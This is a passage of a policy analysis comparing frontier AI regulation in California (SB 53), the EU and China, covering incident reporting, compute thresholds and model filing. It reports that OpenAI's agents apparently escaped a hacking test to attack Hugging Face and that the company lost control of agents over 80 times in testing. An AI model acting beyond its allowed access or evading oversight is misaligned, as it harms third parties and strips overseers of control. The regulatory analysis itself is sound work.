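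In June 2025 experts working for the governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no specific standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

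The approach still has a practical advantage for a state with few AI specialists. A technical standard for frontier models takes experts to write and may be out of date within a year, whereas a company can revise its own rules whenever its models change. Officials then have to check whether the company did what it promised, which is easier than deciding what it should have promised.

### The duties

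The Act applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review every year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | The public |
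| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with summaries of risk assessments from large ones | By the day of release | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
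| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

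The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and handles models that get around its oversight. It must also describe the company's approach to outside evaluators, but the Act does not require the company to hire any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

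A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The same company could face a fine of 15 million euros under the EU's AI Act. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on penalties does not cover them, so they face no fine under it if they fail to report.

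The summaries of internal risk are probably the most valuable part of the law, because they give the state regular information about internal deployment, a subject the EU's AI Act largely leaves out. But the company designs and carries out the underlying assessments itself, and a lot can change in the three months between summaries.

### One incident report, from the company to the state

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for that month's attack on Hugging Face. If the attack was a "critical safety incident" and OpenAI discovered it that day, the company had until 4 August to report it.

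The company decides first whether the incident qualifies. The Act lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

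The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far below the threshold for a catastrophe, so only the last kind of incident could apply. That kind excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking a test designed to make them hack, but not to make them escape or deceive OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the exclusion. Another surprising gap in the definition is that a spy could copy all the weights of a frontier model without triggering a report under the first heading, unless somebody got hurt.

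If OpenAI decided that the attack qualified, it would fill in a form on a secure website. The form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report and can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

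The public would not see the report, because the Act exempts it from California's public records law. There is also no public record of whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one about the summer's break-ins. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand the list of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom wanted the list to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the break-ins. The order suggests that his office doubted whether the existing definition covered them.

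### What the emergency office can check

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It takes AI reports through a portal on the page of its cybersecurity centre, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also use the portal, but the office does not have to review their reports.

The Act gives the office no power to test a model, inspect a company or demand more documents. A developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it but does not have to. An official who finds a report vague can ask questions and, if the answers are poor, alert the Attorney General, who has broader powers to investigate. In practice, the office can check whether a report is complete and consistent with what the company has published, but it cannot easily check whether it is true.

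The number of AI specialists the office employs for this work is not publicly known. SB 53 provided no money for them, although the state can fund posts through its ordinary budget. Under the Act, researchers would also get computing power from a public cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and combine the information, so outsiders may learn how many incidents there were but not which models or companies they involved. Because few companies train models of this size, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous. No report was due in the law's first year, and the public still doesn't know how many incidents developers reported.

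Employees are the other check on what companies report. The Act bars developers from punishing "covered employees" who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about a complaint. But the term covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents reaching the internet might not qualify.

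*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes that narrow definition to late amendments. The Act preserves the state's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Those employees have weaker protection when they report a danger that breaks no law.

### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026, gives the fullest account of the thinking behind SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer, working with Marta Ziosi and eleven others. The report describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Because developers hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims,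 and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California still has to settle several basic questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail is especially difficult. The state learns little from a vague framework, which is almost impossible to violate, while a detailed one exposes the company to penalties for every promise it breaks. Unless officials insist on detail, companies have a good legal reason to promise less at the next yearly review.

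The writers say that California will need more evaluation capacity, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. The state has begun work on the first. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to use these assessors or auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

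One of those pitfalls is a shortage of independent people to do the auditing. The notes on the Carnegie report's contributors show how closely regulators, developers and researchers are connected. Of the 18 people in its writing and advisory groups, six have notes recording a new employer:

| Contributor | Worked on the report while at | Now at |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
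| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute |

One of the six joined the office that receives the reports, and two joined companies that the office oversees. Cuéllar had also helped lead the 2025 report on which the legislature based SB 53. None of this is improper, and a company that employs people who understand the law may comply with it better. But the state has to compete with the companies for advisers as well as engineers, and it risks regulatory capture if its staff and the people they regulate keep coming from the same few institutions. Eighteen people are a small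 and well-connected sample, so the notes can't show how common such moves are.

### The first year

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for any model with a high hacking risk, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level of risk but lacked the safeguards. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the possible violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

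In May OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

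The second allegation looks stronger than the first because anyone can check whether the tiers appear in the published documents, without having to interpret an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI could still argue that its other assessments are equivalent, but that is hard to maintain for loss of control if no equivalent assessment exists. A small non-profit found the problem by reading public documents, without model access or a subpoena. SB 53 made that possible by turning a company's published promises into legal duties.

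In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after it told the public about the attack. Three weeks later, the European Commission had still not announced a formal case.

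The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws let a court order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty, which may explain the choice. The Attorney General also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

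The fines themselves could be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might instead count every misleading statement separately, which could produce a much larger sum.

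According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

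The 80 incidents are nevertheless the best available measure of what SB 53's reporting system may miss. Most of them probably fell outside the Act's narrow definition, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report them. The state learned the total only after the Attorney General used his investigative powers, and it still lacked the details when he sued.

Newsom has since moved towards the kind of law he vetoed. On 18 November his administration published recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed wider incident reporting and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Its agencies prepared the proposals in two months, but most would need new legislation.

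### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. If the Hugging Face attack met the New York law's definition of an incident, the shorter deadline would have required a report by about 23 July.

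A financial regulator may be better suited to this work than an emergency office, because it is used to questioning companies that know more than it does and reading internal risk reports critically. But its staff know banks and insurers, so New York will have to recruit AI specialists from the same small pool.

None of this helps much with dangers from other kinds of developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting system limited to frontier developers would probably miss such an attack. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need additional legislation, but they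 did not want to burden those companies yet.

### Paperwork, patchwork and pre-emption

Critics of SB 53 see it as paperwork without verification, since companies write the rules, test themselves and summarise the results. The American Enterprise Institute replies that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The law's first year gives some support to both views. The published frameworks let outsiders catch apparent violations, which detailed rules from 2025 might not have done. But no penalty under SB 53 is known to have followed, and the most important facts about the summer's incidents came from the companies' own disclosures and from an investigation under other powers.

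Developers complain instead that each state can set its own deadlines, definitions and forms. A company can handle different deadlines by meeting the shortest one everywhere. Different definitions are harder to handle, because lawyers may have to decide separately for each state whether the same event is reportable while engineers are still trying to understand it. These differences add costs, but the costs are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and METR's guide for developers already covers all three states. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on the subject.

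Some opponents would prefer Congress to override state laws altogether. Frontier models are sold nationwide and raise questions of national security, so there is a good case for a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom defended state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

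Congress could also block the state laws without replacing them, which would remove one of the few legal duties on American developers to report what happens inside their companies. The White House's voluntary framework would be a poor substitute, because it was not designed for reporting accidents.

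## Compute thresholds and how they age

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). SB 53 sets it at 10^26, ten times as high. President Biden used the same figure as SB 53 in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked.

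Thresholds like these age in two ways. Companies spend more on training every year, so ordinary models soon cross a threshold that legislators set for exceptional ones. Meanwhile, better techniques give advanced abilities to models that stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss even more of the small, capable ones.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models, but they conceded in Recital 111 of the AI Act's preamble that people might understand a model's full abilities better once it was in use. The amount of computation used in training gives an earlier indication. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts because it has to allocate the chips in advance.

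In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run. A company that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it made the estimate. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

An official can apply a compute threshold by comparing two numbers, which suits a small office. The threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

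However, the company itself supplies the compute figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check that figure or to find undisclosed training runs. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's own scientists, also treats verification as an open challenge. A developer whose model is 40 times over the threshold gains little by understating its compute, but a company near the threshold has more reason to do so, and a company that reports nothing is the hardest to notice.

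### The arithmetic

The guidelines give a simple estimate for many language models:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore uses:

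6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

That is just over the EU threshold. A model of the same size would need about 167 trillion training tokens, more than eight times as many, to reach California's threshold.

The permitted error matters for models this close to a threshold. A company could estimate 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25, and so never notify the Commission. The formula also assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. If the model above used 20 billion of its 100 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 2.4 × 10^24, well under both thresholds.

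A company can count chips instead:

computation = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days, and 100,000 would reach California's in the same time.

### More models cross the line

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the EU threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. It was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

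| Line | Models by about mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 33, and perhaps 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 (California) | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030 |

The forecast for the EU threshold comes from GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the other figures come from Epoch AI. These figures are uncertain, partly because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. In Epoch AI's alternative scenarios, the number of models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 ranges from about 10 to 80. Epoch AI counts only notable models and does not count later versions of the same base model separately.

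California's compute threshold is ageing in the same way as the EU's, but later. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. California's revenue test limits the effect somewhat, because the main duties apply only to large developers.

The AI Office has no such filter. If its safety unit still had 36 people when GovAI's forecast came true, each person would supervise about three to eight models. The work would grow more slowly than the number of models, since many of them would come from the same companies and share documents. But the unit would still spend time on models far behind the frontier.

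### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same computation. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training computation of models whose real figures it already knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU line, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its real total. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither result is conclusive. Still, a model can be on one side of the line by computation and on the other by ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours strict thresholds, accepts that better techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

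Distillation is an easier way to stay below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a small model on a large one's outputs does not have to count the computation used to train the large model. It does have to count the computation used to generate the outputs if they are not public, but this adds little relative to the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a 100-billion-parameter model. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24, so the total is about a third of the EU threshold.

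Small models can still deserve attention. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 operations, yet METR tested it before its release.

Companies that modify someone else's model get a further allowance. They generally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training computation, according to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. For the model in the worked example, that is 4 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation.

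Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The law already counts the computation it uses, but the total no longer indicates much about a model's ability. The EU counts computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's total includes reinforcement learning and other later changes. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, so two models with the same total could differ greatly depending on how their developers used that computation.

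Reinforcement learning also makes total training computation harder to estimate in advance and harder for outsiders to check. A developer can keep training a model after release, so an EU provider has to keep a running total throughout the model's life. Epoch AI did not try to infer the training computation of o1 or o3 from their scores, because these models also use extra computation when they answer.

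*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found that all of them base their thresholds on training computation and none imposes duties based on computation used when a model runs. Yet a model can do more when it has more computation at that stage, as AISI's warning about low-budget tests implies.

Adding this use to the training total would not help. A thousand attempts at a task by the 100-billion-parameter model, at 10 million tokens each, would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, one six-thousandth of the compute used to train it. A law on use would need its own measure, and officials would need to know what customers were doing. *Beyond Training* still describes training thresholds as a useful first screen, which seems right as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe.

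### How the laws can change

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by legislators. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Article 97* requires it to consult experts from the member states first. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The wait is shorter if both agree not to object.

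At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by about half in three months and doubles in six. The formal procedure is therefore fast enough to keep a threshold reasonably current, but the Commission has to start it.

Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for the threshold (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi,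 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September, and no change is known to have followed.

Anyone could see that the frontier had moved, so a lack of information from developers does not explain this delay. Choosing a new threshold is harder. Epoch AI had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and 23 of those would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as well as two models from the French company Mistral. The Commission may reasonably have hesitated to release so many models from the strictest duties before it had another way to cover the dangerous ones. Companies also want rules that don't change every few months.

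In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The legislature has not updated the definitions yet. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The committee's version of the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency, from 2027, update which models the bill covered.

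The final arrangement keeps the decision with elected legislators but slows it somewhat. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, so the bill took almost a year to take effect. If legislators acted on the first recommendations at the same pace, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, two years after the original one took effect. At Epoch AI's rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 21-fold in those two years.

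### Other ways to decide who is covered

Regulators could use a different trigger, but the more directly it measures danger, the more information and staff it tends to require.

| Trigger | Information the regulator needs | Staff it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | An estimate from the company | Very few, unless the company objects | Misses small, capable models |
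| Company size | Revenue figures | Very few | Misses well-funded companies with few sales |
| Capability tests | Access to a working model | Specialists, for days or weeks per model | Results come after training |
| Case-by-case designation | Technical details, test results and user numbers | Specialists and lawyers for each model | Slow, and relies on someone noticing the model |

Revenue is easy to check and stays meaningful when training methods change. It also suits duties that cover internal deployment, because a company's size doesn't depend on which models it has released. But it is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no revenue could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still escape most of SB 53's duties.

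Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on them, for hacking capabilities only. But they are slow as a first screen. If testing each model took two weeks, one team would need more than a year to test the 30 models that Epoch AI expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Tests also happen too late to warn a regulator that training is about to begin.

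The EU already combines its threshold with individual decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The guidelines compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so a provider with a model just over 10^25 has a better argument each year. Before rejecting that argument, the Commission must assess the evidence, send a draft decision and hear the provider's reply, so an outdated threshold could use up the staff time that a simple number was meant to save.

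The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can consider how many users the model has, how independently it works and which tools it can use. The provider of a designated model has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and may have replaced the model by then.

Designation is the Act's best answer to distillation and better algorithms. The Commission has had this power since August 2025, but no designation is publicly known. The Scientific Panel did not meet until the summer of 2026, and in its internal note the Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. A company whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify the Office, so officials would have to find the model themselves through public tests, complaints or reports from other governments.

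## China's fast and narrow rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), brought a rule for generative AI into force 258 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable 44 months after the same launch. The CAC moved quickly by writing short, provisional rules for one technology at a time. It also checks services before public release, but it looks mainly for forbidden content and largely leaves out the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

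### Before and after ChatGPT

The first of the two rules covers "deep synthesis", the CAC's term for using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. The second covers "generative AI services", a more familiar term for largely the same thing.

| Step | Deep-synthesis provisions | Interim measures for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 28 January 2022 | April 2023 |
| Adopted by the CAC | 3 November 2022 | 23 May 2023 |
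| Issued | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| Published online | 11 December 2022 | 13 July 2023 |
| In force | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The adoption dates come from the official texts, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC issued the first rule five days before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. But it did not put the final text online until 11 December, according to Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023).

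Neuillé (2025) is only partly right to argue, in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, that ChatGPT made the first rule and its terminology obsolete almost at once. In AGORA's translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 23 already covered "question-and-answer dialogues", and Article 17 required "smart dialogue" services to label text that might mislead people. Providers also had to verify users' identities, file their services with the CAC and assess the security of new products.

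The first rule's main gap was in how companies make a model. It required them to keep training data secure and protect personal information, but did not cover whether the data was accurate or infringed copyright. The 2023 text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), added both subjects, along with rules for the people who label training data. It also made providers responsible as producers of the content their models generate. That was probably the biggest change, because it gave chatbot companies a strong reason to control every answer.

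The CAC made these corrections quickly. Its public consultation closed in May 2023, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and the CAC adopted the final text the same month. The final version was more lenient than the draft, so the consultation had some effect.

### One technology at a time

The two rules belong to a longer series. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm survey of Chinese AI rules, traces the series from rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, through labelling rules for AI-generated content in September 2025, to rules on AI companions in 2026.

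These are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue under delegated powers. They rank below national laws but are binding (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*). The CAC can therefore issue them without waiting for the legislature.

The CAC also reuses its own procedures. The generative AI measures have only 24 articles, and Article 17 requires providers to follow the filing procedure from the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. The companion rules took effect in July 2026, and by the end of October the CAC had accepted a filing from a companion service. Setting up a new system for each technology would have taken much longer.

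China has been slower with broad legislation. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed the rules in October. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the state planning commission promised in July to speed up the legislation.

### Filing a model, step by step

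China has two filing tracks. The older one, for algorithms, is largely a formality, and the 2022 rule let companies file up to 10 working days after launching a service. The newer one, for large models, is much harder, and a public chatbot usually has to go through both. The most detailed account of the newer track comes from a pseudonymous researcher, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Pi and colleagues describe a similar process two years later:

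1. The company files its algorithm online, with its business licence, the names of responsible staff, a description of the product and a security self-assessment.
2. It prepares a second set of documents for the model. These include a longer self-assessment, the user agreement, rules for data labelling, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model and its training data, usually against a national standard.
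4. It gives the provincial CAC office accounts for trying the model before launch. If the testers are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and submits it again.
5. The provincial office forwards the file to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
6. The CAC publishes the service's name and filing number. The company then has 10 working days to report any change to the information it filed.

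It is unclear who does the testing in the fourth step. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that provincial officials test models themselves, while others said these officials only pass on documents. Some also said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, which they did not name.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, in a compliance guide, estimates three to six months. Even a two-month process could delay a company by a large part of a product cycle.

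The number of approved services rose from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which use models already filed, had completed a simpler local registration.

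The CAC publishes only successful filings, so a pass rate can't be calculated. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. Some companies may spend a long time doing so.

### What the tests measure

The national standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks:

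| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
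| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every question on a sensitive topic. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None is specifically about whether a model can hack into computers, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. "Endangering national security" might cover instructions for a weapon, but the standard has no separate test for that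 ability.

The pass marks are averages, so they would suit such dangers poorly anyway. The company's bank of risky questions must contain at least 2,000 questions but needs only 20 on some of the risks. A model could fail all 20 questions on one of those risks, which is 1% of the bank, and still easily score above 90%. That is tolerable if the failures are occasional rude or inaccurate answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. The CAC can still hold up a model that meets the pass marks, since officials can do their own tests.

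The standard does require some technical security measures. Companies must check their models for backdoors, audit the code they use and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve customers. These precautions are useful but would not show what a model can do as an agent.

### What officials learn, and what they miss

Filing gives officials a good view of the market. They learn who runs a service, how many people use it each month, where its training data came from and how it performed in the company's tests. They also get to use the service before the public does. The UK's AISI often gets early access too, but it can't stop a launch.

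Officials can also learn about a company early from the register. Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 list of algorithms, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. But DeepSeek had only two registrations by November 2025, so officials don't necessarily get a new filing with every new model. The national standard lets companies do their own safety assessments after major updates.

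Officials learn less about work inside a company, because Article 2 of the interim measures exempts the research, development and use of generative AI that is not offered to the public in mainland China. A rule with this exemption would probably not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that China's rules cover AI-generated content more completely than any other regime's but do not cover AI agents at all.

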